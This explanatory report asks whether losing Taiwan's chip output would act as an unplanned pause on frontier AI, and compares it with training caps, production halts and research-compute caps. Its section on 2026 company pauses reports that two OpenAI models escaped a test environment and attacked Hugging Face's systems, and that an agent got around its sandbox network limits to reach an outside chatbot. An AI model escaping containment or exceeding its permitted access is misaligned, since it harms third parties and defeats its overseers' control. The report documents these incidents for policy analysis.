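# Would a chip supply shock act as an unplanned pause on frontier AI?

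## Why might losing chip output slow frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train and run them on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. The computing power these chips supply, or compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Most of the world's leading-edge chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims and which lies in an earthquake zone. A chip supply shock is a sudden, unplanned loss of most of that new output, whatever the cause.

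Some researchers and campaigners want AI developers to pause work on more capable models so that safety research and regulation can catch up. A chip supply shock might have a similar effect without anyone choosing it. That depends on how companies make accelerators, how long the factories would be out of action, and what AI companies do with the chips they already have.

### From design to finished accelerator

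Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, has no chip factories. It designs the circuits with specialised software and sends them to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the rest of the supply chain. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) typically fabricates the processor, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory, and a packaging line joins the two. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble the systems that go into data centres.

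Fabrication is the hardest step to copy. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say this takes hundreds of precision steps. Lithography machines print the patterns with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The industry names each generation of process after a length, such as 5 nanometres (nm) or 3 nm. These names no longer match the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means denser circuits. Yadav and Reason give densities of about 185 million transistors per square millimetre at 5 nm and 315 million at 3 nm.

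High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that it spends less time idle, waiting for data. Two of its three makers, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American but also runs memory fabs in Taiwan. Advanced packaging then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is particularly important for high-end accelerators.

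An accelerator needs all of these parts, so the scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be finished. A shock could therefore stop accelerator production without affecting the fabs that make the processors.

### How much of this is in Taiwan

Writers often put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), from a think tank in Washington, still gave that number in May 2026. Yet Bloomberg Economics, in a February 2026 analysis of possible crises in the Taiwan Strait, put the island's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%. (Logic chips compute, whereas memory chips store data.)

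The two figures differ mostly because they describe different years. The higher one usually comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2019. South Korea had the other 8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*. By 2022, Taiwan had 69% and South Korea had 31%, according to association data in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. The same data include a forecast of 47% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States in 2032. Bloomberg's 62% is based on 2024 capacity and fits this decline.

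For AI, 62% is probably too low. It covers all cutting-edge logic capacity, including fabs that make phone processors and have never made a frontier accelerator. Accelerator designers have relied almost entirely on TSMC. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting essay, put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 100%, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the dependence on Taiwan as "sole-source". TSMC now makes some chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's own share is below 100%. Even so, losing all of Taiwan's output would at first cut the supply of new accelerators by closer to the old 90% figure than to 62%.

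TSMC earns 70% of the world's foundry revenue, according to Bloomberg. In 2025, 74% of its wafer revenue came from processes of 7 nm and below.

### What could stop output

A war or a blockade would cut chip output the most. In Bloomberg Economics' model, a blockade cuts output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60%, roughly Taiwan's share of the chips they use. A war between the United States and China cuts it by 75% outside China, because shipping disruption and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging also hold back fabs in other countries. The model assumes that production falls in line with chip supply. Stockpiles would make the fall smaller, while reliance on chips that no one else can make, such as accelerators, would make it larger.

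Chip output could stop even if the fabs were not hit directly. The 2023 essay lists about a dozen ways output could end or go elsewhere, including sabotage by TSMC's own staff or by American or Chinese forces, a lack of imported gases, and toolmakers switching off their software from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, also said publicly that "nobody can control TSMC by force." Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan could credibly threaten to blow up its fabs, but they find quiet sabotage plausible. They note that the lithography machines might not run for even a day without skilled people tending them. A wider war could also disrupt memory chip production. In *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC*, Morales describes one analyst's scenario in which the fighting also cripples South Korea's chip industry.

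Earthquakes and power cuts have caused milder disruptions. After the September 1999 earthquake, power cuts closed the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, for six days, and memory prices tripled. In December 2020, a one-hour power cut stopped production for several days at a memory fab in Taiwan that normally made 8.8% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. *United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (US-Taiwan Business Council, 2023) describes both cases. TSMC's large Taiwanese fabs are spread across the north, centre and south of the island, so one earthquake would be unlikely to stop them all.

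A shortage of a key material would affect fabs everywhere, not only in Taiwan. Ukraine and Russia supplied 40 to 50% of the world's neon before the 2022 invasion. Chipmakers coped by using less, recycling more and finding other suppliers. Helium became a concern in 2026, when the war in Iran halted production in Qatar, the source of 34% of world supply. China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers also need, and has already restricted exports of both.

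A failure in memory would look different again. TSMC could go on making processors, but they would sit in storage until HBM arrived.

None of these accidents and shortages stopped most leading-edge output, even briefly. A loss that lasted for years would almost certainly require a war, a long blockade or the destruction of fabs.

### How long recovery would take

If Taiwan's chip output were lost, buyers would turn first to fabs elsewhere, but those fabs had little spare capacity in 2026. The Stimson Center counted one working TSMC fab in Arizona out of six planned. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reported that TSMC intends to open the next one sooner than it first announced and to make more advanced chips in Japan. Buyers could also turn to Samsung and Intel, but Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for leading-edge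 wafers at 110 to 120% of capacity, with both firms already being considered for orders TSMC cannot fill. TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026) reports that customers have taken all of TSMC's 3 nm capacity through 2027.

Logic chips from one manufacturer are also not direct substitutes for those from another, according to *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. To switch fabs, engineers must rework the design for the new process, and the new fab then needs time to raise its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A wafer made in Arizona becomes an accelerator only if a packaging line outside Taiwan has room for it.

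AI companies can pay more for chips than most buyers, which would help them after a shock. The 2043 essay roughly estimates that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers in early 2023, which left room in principle for a hundredfold increase at the expense of phones and laptops. AI now uses a far larger share, so less capacity remains to be diverted, but there is still some. Because the surviving fabs would serve the highest bidders, the supply of AI accelerators could recover well before the supply of chips in general.

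Published estimates of the recovery time run from under two years to fifteen:

- 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC. The figure comes from a report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.
- Two to five years for the United States and its allies to build and equip enough fabs to offset the loss of Taiwan. This is the estimate of Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a study for the RAND Corporation. They call their own assumptions about tools, permits and labour optimistic.
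- Perhaps 15 years of world microprocessor output at the level of the early 2000s. The LessWrong post takes this from an older discussion and itself calls it "more apocalyptic".

These numbers measure different things. Twenty months is the time a rival needs to match TSMC's technology, which takes only one good production line. Replacing Taiwan's output means building many fabs, and the 2043 essay allows three to five years for each, though companies can build several at once. The 15-year figure is for a case in which the world loses the engineers as well as the buildings, and toolmakers, material suppliers and fabs must all rebuild together. The analyst in Morales's article says electronics would be "turned back" by 15 to 20 years, meaning the technology would be that old, but gives no estimate of how long recovery would take.

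How long chip output stayed down would depend heavily on the state of the EUV machines. About 150 existed at the end of 2022, and ASML expected to make about 60 more the following year. Yadav and Reason say TSMC has half of all ASML's machines. On those numbers, replacing TSMC's share would have taken ASML's entire production for about 15 months, plus time for installation and calibration. If a blockade ended with the fabs intact and their staff still in Taiwan, the machines would not need replacing, and output could return in months.

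The 2043 essay cites the shortage that began in 2020 as evidence that the chip industry expands slowly. Carmakers lost about 11 million vehicles of production in 2021 for lack of chips, and chipmakers needed more than three years to catch up. The comparison is imperfect because cars mostly use cheap chips from older processes, where foundries had little incentive to invest, while AI buyers would offer far better prices. However, leading-edge fabs are harder to build. TSMC plans to raise its investment from $41 billion in 2025 to $52 to 56 billion in 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, but money spent now on new fabs will yield few chips for several years.

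Two to five years is the best supported of these ranges for a complete and lasting loss of Taiwan's chip output. It is also the only one that estimates how long it would take to replace the lost volume of chips, which is what AI companies would be short of.

### From fewer chips to slower progress

An AI company uses compute in three ways. A final training run produces a new model and can occupy a huge number of accelerators for weeks or months. Experiments test research ideas, usually at a smaller scale. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. The same accelerators can do most of this work, so a company short of chips has to choose which use to cut.

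A chip supply shock would reduce the flow of new accelerators that factories add each year, but not the stock, or installed base, already working in data centres. If the flow fell to zero tomorrow, AI companies would still have all the compute they have today, but it would stop growing.

Losing chip output might slow frontier AI by limiting the growth of training compute. A training run's compute is the product of the number of accelerators, the speed of each, the fraction of that speed the software uses, and the length of the run. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimated that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Hardware efficiency improved more slowly, so the report attributes the growth mainly to higher spending. Much of that spending went on more and newer chips. Without new chips, a company can enlarge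 its training runs only by drawing on existing hardware.

In June 2023, the 2043 essay argued that if China invaded Taiwan, the chip output available for AGI would fall drastically "for many years", because other fabs had no free capacity and moving a design takes time. The essay was about transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at or above human level, cheaply enough to change the world economy. It estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year, which together imply a 30% chance of a delay past 2042 from war alone.

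Part of that conclusion rests on a demanding definition, which requires enough AI workers to do a tenth of the world's labour. The essay estimates that running them would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers of late-2030s chips. In 2022 the world made about 2 million leading-edge wafers. Deployment on that scale needs a flow of new chips, but developing a more capable model needs far fewer, so the argument is weaker for frontier development than for economy-wide use of AI. Yadav and Reason also see access to cutting-edge chips as a critical bottleneck, but they think a determined government could train frontier models on older chips at up to 10 or 20 times the cost.

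Governments might also use this mechanism on purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a quota on chip production, which would cap the compute available for AI, slow its growth and possibly let safety work catch up. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which some slowdowns were unplanned. China seized TSMC's fabs in about a third of the most recent games, mainly to gain compute, and Western AI companies fell back significantly. These games are weak evidence about the size of the effect, since the people who ran them had built in the importance of compute.

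The later LessWrong post focused more on timing. Its author argued that China might act against Taiwan for older reasons, and might do so before either government took advanced AI seriously, whereas most AI forecasts assume that any conflict over Taiwan would be about AI. At the time, a prediction market gave a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030. The author wrote that a conflict "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI by disrupting access to compute", but described these thoughts as mostly speculation and asked for proper models. The post relied on forecasters whose median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, fell in the 2030s. Its author conceded that their models still gave a substantial chance of superintelligence before 2030, and that readers who expect it that early should put less weight on the argument. If superintelligence arrived that soon, a shock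 would have less time to slow progress towards it.

The argument faces several objections. The accelerators already in data centres would keep working, and there may be enough of them for training runs larger than any so far. Companies could move compute from serving customers to research. Researchers would keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Training existing models further, and letting them reason for longer on each question, might raise capabilities without new hardware. The accelerator shortage of 2023 and 2024 did not stop frontier progress. Once factories reopened, a rush of new chips could make up much of the lost ground. Safety researchers also need compute, and might gain little from the delay. A shortage that began with a war could also leave governments more determined to race.

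## How does a halt in chip production differ from a cap on training runs?

Governments could deliberately pause AI development in several ways, such as stopping factories from making accelerators (a production halt) or limiting how much compute goes into training a model, whatever hardware its developer owns (a training cap). No government has done either across the AI industry, but researchers and campaigners have drafted plans for both, and in 2026 two leading companies stopped some of their own training for a few weeks. A production halt and a training cap would take effect at different times and allow different activities to continue, so a chip supply shock could resemble one kind of pause and not another.

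### Limits on training

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. The letter did not ask anyone to stop buying chips or running existing models, and it stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It set no numerical limit on training, and OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took. No leading developer stopped training in response.

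Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a much stricter pause that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, which would sort training runs by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that make up a run:

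- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree before training began.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train without asking.

The upper limit was already below the frontier when MIRI published it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using all of them, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to any one of them. The coalition could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

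Inspectors could enforce such a cap only if they knew where the accelerators were and what they were being used for. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Inspectors would then check power use, network traffic and the operators' own records. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but could not train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

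The agreement would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, capabilities would keep rising under a fixed cap. The ban would also cover better chip designs, better ways of making AI chips, and methods for spreading one training run over many small sites.

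Chip production would continue, however. The coalition would track each accelerator from the fab to the data centre and close only the factories it could not monitor. It could also limit yearly output to replacements for ageing chips and a modest expansion, much like the production quota that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers. The aim would be to stop countries from stockpiling chips that would let them develop superintelligence quickly if they left the agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss a complete ban on making AI chips only as a fallback in case tracking fails, because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

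The limits would have no end date. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of successful results in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend), agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Either the United States or China could veto a change. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not yet exist.

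Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a looser policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead supports pacing, which means slowing development without necessarily stopping it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he has proposed a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because a developer can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

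### Limits on chips

MIRI keeps a halt in chip production as a fallback, but supporters of a hardware moratorium would begin with it. One call for such a moratorium in 2026 proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new accelerators for data centres that train AI. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with the companies that run fabs. Owners of existing accelerators could still use them for anything, including training.

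The main argument for halting chip production is that a halt would be easier to verify than a cap on training runs. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and depends on ASML's EUV machines, so a country could hardly build one in secret. Data centres are easier to hide, and outsiders cannot easily tell what software they are running.

MIRI's researchers are more optimistic about finding data centres. They think clusters of 100,000 accelerators are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be very hard to find. Both sides can therefore agree that a training site as large as today's frontier ones would be hard to hide. They disagree more about whether inspectors could find the smaller sites and reliably tell what the chips were doing.

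They also disagree about the accelerators that companies already own. Supporters of the moratorium accept that dangerous training runs might still be possible on existing clusters, but expect the halt to prevent the larger runs that would have come later. Scher and colleagues consider this too weak, arguing that existing chips might still be numerous enough to train a dangerous model even if they became a small fraction of the world's total. The same objection applies to a chip supply shock, which would also leave existing accelerators in place.

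The 2026 proposal defines the moratorium's beginning more clearly than its end. Governments could let production resume in small steps, but the proposal only roughly sketches the conditions, and its author is far more confident that development should stop than about when it should restart.

### Limits on research compute

A training cap alone would leave most of a developer's experiments untouched, because they are usually much smaller than its final training runs. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limiting experiments directly. Each company would use no more than about 15% of its compute for capabilities research.

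The definition of capabilities research includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, and any use of the company's own models to help with this work. It also includes research that makes a model both safer and more capable. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers, conduct safety research that adds little to capabilities, and run software that monitors for misuse.

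To show compliance, the company would log every job on its accelerators, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals. In the version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest doing this every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. They note that a company could cheat, for example by running experiments on compute it left out of its accounts or by labeling capabilities work as safety work. They think the basic method would fail under strong pressure to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

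In one hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would remove about three-quarters of the compute for that research. Because the cap limits a share, the permitted amount would grow as the company bought more chips. Once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold, the company could use as much for capabilities research as it did before the cap. If it could get no new chips, the permitted amount would stay the same. A research-compute cap would therefore slow development for longer if there were also a chip supply shock.

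### What companies actually paused in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to stop. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Early tests also suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might cross the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI cited both in its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

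OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article adds that OpenAI's new monitoring used extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covered.

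The second stop was broader. On 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, got around the network limits of its training environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its latest generation of models, evaluating them and running them with access to tools. The halt applied only inside the company. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, and that OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

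OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. It expects to pause again as new problems appear.

Anthropic's delay is longer but covers less. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers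 that store what a model has learned. No incident prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues, and customers can still use existing Claude models. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress on safety by January.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. According to 刘, OpenAI's August announcement drew a similar suspicion, that a company could use safety as an excuse when a training run was going badly. Regular audited figures of the kind Larsen and Dean propose would help show whether compute had moved away from capabilities research.

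These company pauses resemble a temporary training cap. Each one stopped a particular kind of training, kept products running and left the company to judge when it was safe to continue. None limited purchases of accelerators, so if Anthropic's stock of chips grows between November and January, the delayed model could train on more hardware than it would have had without the delay.

### Four ways to restrict compute

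The table compares the designs above with a chip supply shock. The training cap column assumes a government limit like MIRI's, but without MIRI's other rules on research and chip production.

| | Production halt | Training cap | Research-compute cap | Chip supply shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it restricts** | All new accelerators | The compute in any one training run | The share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research | Most new leading-edge chips, including those for phones |
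| **When it starts to bind** | Later, as companies run short of existing chips to reassign | At once, for any run above the limit | At once, for any company above the limit | Later, as with a production halt |
| **What stays allowed** | Any use of existing accelerators | Smaller runs, inference and buying chips | Serving customers, safety research and buying chips | Any use of existing accelerators, and making new ones wherever fabs still work |
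| **Who can end it, and when** | Governments, when their conditions are met | Governments, when their conditions are met | The company, or a regulator if the cap becomes law | No single authority; it ends as fabs reopen or others replace them |
| **Whether outsiders can see compliance** | Fairly easily, because fabs are hard to hide | Only with inspectors in data centres | Only with detailed logs and an auditor | There is no rule to comply with |
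| **What accumulates meanwhile** | Better algorithms and chip designs | Accelerators, as well as better algorithms | Accelerators and safety research, with slower gains in algorithms | Better algorithms and chip designs, and new fabs elsewhere |

A training cap would stop large runs on the day it took effect, even though companies would have plenty of hardware for them, whereas a halt in chip production would restrict training only later. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the legal limit under the cap. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take 28 hours and 100,000 would take less than three hours, so a frontier developer could reach the limit in an afternoon. Buying more chips would not allow the developer to train a bigger model, but it could still use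 them to serve customers, and they would be available for large runs if the cap ended.

A halt in chip production would not affect training runs already under way. Data centres would keep receiving chips for a while as suppliers shipped finished accelerators from stock. After that the installed base would stop growing, but companies could keep enlarging their largest training runs as long as they had other uses of compute to cut. Suppose a developer's biggest run uses a quarter of its accelerators, and it wants each year's run to use four times as much compute as the last. It could stay on schedule for one more year by giving the next run all its accelerators. After that the halt would hold it back, though it could still add some compute by training for longer.

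The effects of a rule could therefore vary greatly with how long it lasted. A six-month training cap like the one in the 2023 letter would stop every run above its limit, while a production halt of the same length might not delay any. The missing chips would still affect companies in other ways, such as slower service for customers. A halt of several years would matter much more, because each year's missing chips would add to the shortfall.

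A chip supply shock would therefore add very little to a training cap already in force. The shock would limit how many accelerators companies could buy, but the cap would stop them from using more than a small fraction of the ones they had for any one run.

### Is a supply shock a production halt without the agreement?

On the evidence so far, a chip supply shock resembles a production halt far more than a training cap. A shock and a halt both cut off new accelerators and leave existing ones running, and neither would restrain research into better algorithms. A developer looking only at its own delivery schedule might not notice much difference between the two in the first few months.

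A supply shock would be less complete than a worldwide production halt. A halt would stop accelerator production at every fab, whereas losing Taiwan would leave some output in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere. AI companies could bid for that output, but under a halt they could not legally buy new accelerators at any price.

In another respect, a shock would be harsher than a planned limit, which can allow for maintenance. MIRI's optional production limit, for example, lets owners replace ageing chips. After a shock, companies might struggle to replace accelerators that failed. They could also run short of the other chips a data centre needs, such as ordinary processors and those in networking equipment, which a halt aimed at accelerators would leave in production.

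Companies would also have less time to prepare for a supply shock than for a negotiated production halt. Negotiations could take years, and companies that saw a halt coming could order as many accelerators as possible before it began. An earthquake would come without warning. Companies might foresee a blockade if tension had been building for months, but they would then be competing for capacity at fabs that were already full.

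The biggest difference is that governments and companies would try to keep production down under an agreed halt, but would try to restore it after a shock. Under a halt, export controls would stop any country from equipping new fabs. After a shock, governments would pay for new fabs, ASML would sell every lithography machine it could make, and engineers would continue to improve chip designs for the factories that reopened. An agreed halt could also apply equally to the United States and China, while the effects of a shock would depend on which country's chip supply had suffered more.

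After a supply shock, RAND estimates that building enough capacity to offset the loss of Taiwan would take two to five years, and chip supply would recover whether or not alignment research had progressed. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could keep the limits in place for decades if alignment took that long. To keep AI development slow after chip supply recovered from a shock, they would have to agree on some other limit before the new accelerators arrived.

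## How much compute would remain, and how far could training runs still grow?

How far AI companies could get without new accelerators depends on how many they already have. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that total sales by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch converts each chip by dividing its specified top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one of Google's newest TPUs counts as about 2.3. Real performance varies with the task. Most estimates in the underlying database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction. Subtracting worn-out and broken chips would hardly change the total, since most of the computing power is less than two years old.

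Sales have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. Extending either trend through 2026 gives roughly 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. Other evidence is broadly consistent with this extrapolation. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites held the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July, or 27% of all deployed AI compute. This implies a total of 44 million, which is probably too high for July because the count includes sites still under construction.

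The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. Companies have probably done larger runs since, but they rarely publish the numbers. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could publish them right away.

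The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months. The run would therefore occupy about two million H100s, or about 4% of the world's stock, for three months.

### What a shock would do to the stock

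Suppose the stock of accelerators would have tripled in a year, as it did in 2025. For every 100 accelerators at the start, factories would have added 200. If a shock removed 90% of the new output, they would add only 20. The stock would grow by a fifth, and AI companies would end the year with 40% of the compute they had expected. If the shock removed all new output, the stock would stay at 100, and they would have about 33%. At the slower growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a 90% loss would leave the world with 58 million H100 equivalents after a year instead of 130 million.

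Working computing capacity would keep growing for some months after the factories stopped, because accelerators take time to ship and install. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running if the usual delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. On those figures, installing the rest would have increased the working stock by 25 to 67%, even if every factory had closed then. The backlog of uninstalled chips may be smaller now. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

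Unfinished data centres are a weaker buffer against a chip shortage. Meta's Hyperion site should hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, and Google's Goodnight site should hold two million by October 2027. Builders could keep working on both during a shortage, but most of the accelerators meant for them do not exist yet. An extra building would add compute only where delivered chips lacked space or power.

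### Why the largest run could keep growing

The largest training run could grow even if the world's stock of accelerators did not, because it uses so little of that stock. Written in terms of the stock, a run's compute is:

*accelerators in the world × share used by the run × speed achieved × duration*

If the number of accelerators and their speed stay fixed, a developer can still grow a training run by giving it a larger share of the accelerators and running it for longer. The headroom, or the factor by which the run can grow, is the factor by which the share can increase multiplied by the factor by which the duration can increase.

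Suppose the largest run uses 5% of the world's accelerators for three months, and a developer could raise this to 25% for six months. Training compute could then grow tenfold, because the share would rise fivefold and the duration would double. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* measured the growth of frontier training compute at 4.8-fold a year. At that rate, tenfold growth would take about 1.5 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.8). If a tenth of new chips still arrived, the stock would grow slightly, adding a month or two.

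The developer can use this headroom only once. In 18 months of normal growth, a stock that tripled every year would grow fivefold, so using a larger share of it and training for longer would together need to add only a factor of two. If the stock were frozen, those two changes would have to provide the full tenfold increase. The largest run could still be on schedule after 18 months without new chips, but the developer could not enlarge the next one until more arrived.

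### How long a run can last

Extending a training run from three months to six doubles its compute, a gain equal to about five months of normal growth. But if the run starts on the planned date, it finishes three months later, so the net gain is only about two months of growth.

Beyond a certain length, a longer run also produces a worse model on any given date, because algorithms and chips keep improving and a run that starts later can use the better ones. If the two together improve at a continuous yearly rate *g*, a run of length *T* that must finish on a fixed date gets effective compute proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar, so *g* is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, Epoch gives a range of 6 to 14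 months for this limit.

A chip supply shock would raise the limit, because a developer that cannot buy better chips loses less by starting early. With hardware progress removed, *g* falls to 1.1 and the best length rises to about 11 months. If algorithmic progress also slowed, so that efficiency only doubled each year, the best length would be about 17 months. Commercial pressure favors shorter runs, because a company in the middle of a very long run has no new model to sell while its rivals release theirs.

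Developers have already used some of this room by lengthening their runs. Epoch finds that run duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for around a third of the growth in training compute. One of its analyses projects that frontier runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, and another projects that they will reach a full year around 2029. These trends imply runs of five and a half to seven and a half months at the end of 2026, so the illustration's three-month starting point is probably too short. A developer already training for six months could still double that, but only by going all the way to the raised limit.

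### Many sites and many owners

The illustration's other assumption, that the training run uses 25% of total compute, is harder to defend. A quarter of 50 million H100 equivalents is 12.5 million. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. The run would need about eight sites of that size, or slightly more compute than the 60-odd sites in Liang's count have combined.

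Developers can train one model in several places. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Each site works on different data, and the sites regularly exchange model updates. Links between cities are far slower than those inside a building, so accelerators may sit idle while they wait for updates, and engineers must accept the lost time or find methods that need fewer exchanges. Neither model used anything close to a quarter of the world's accelerators, so these runs are poor evidence that a run that large could be spread over dozens of sites.

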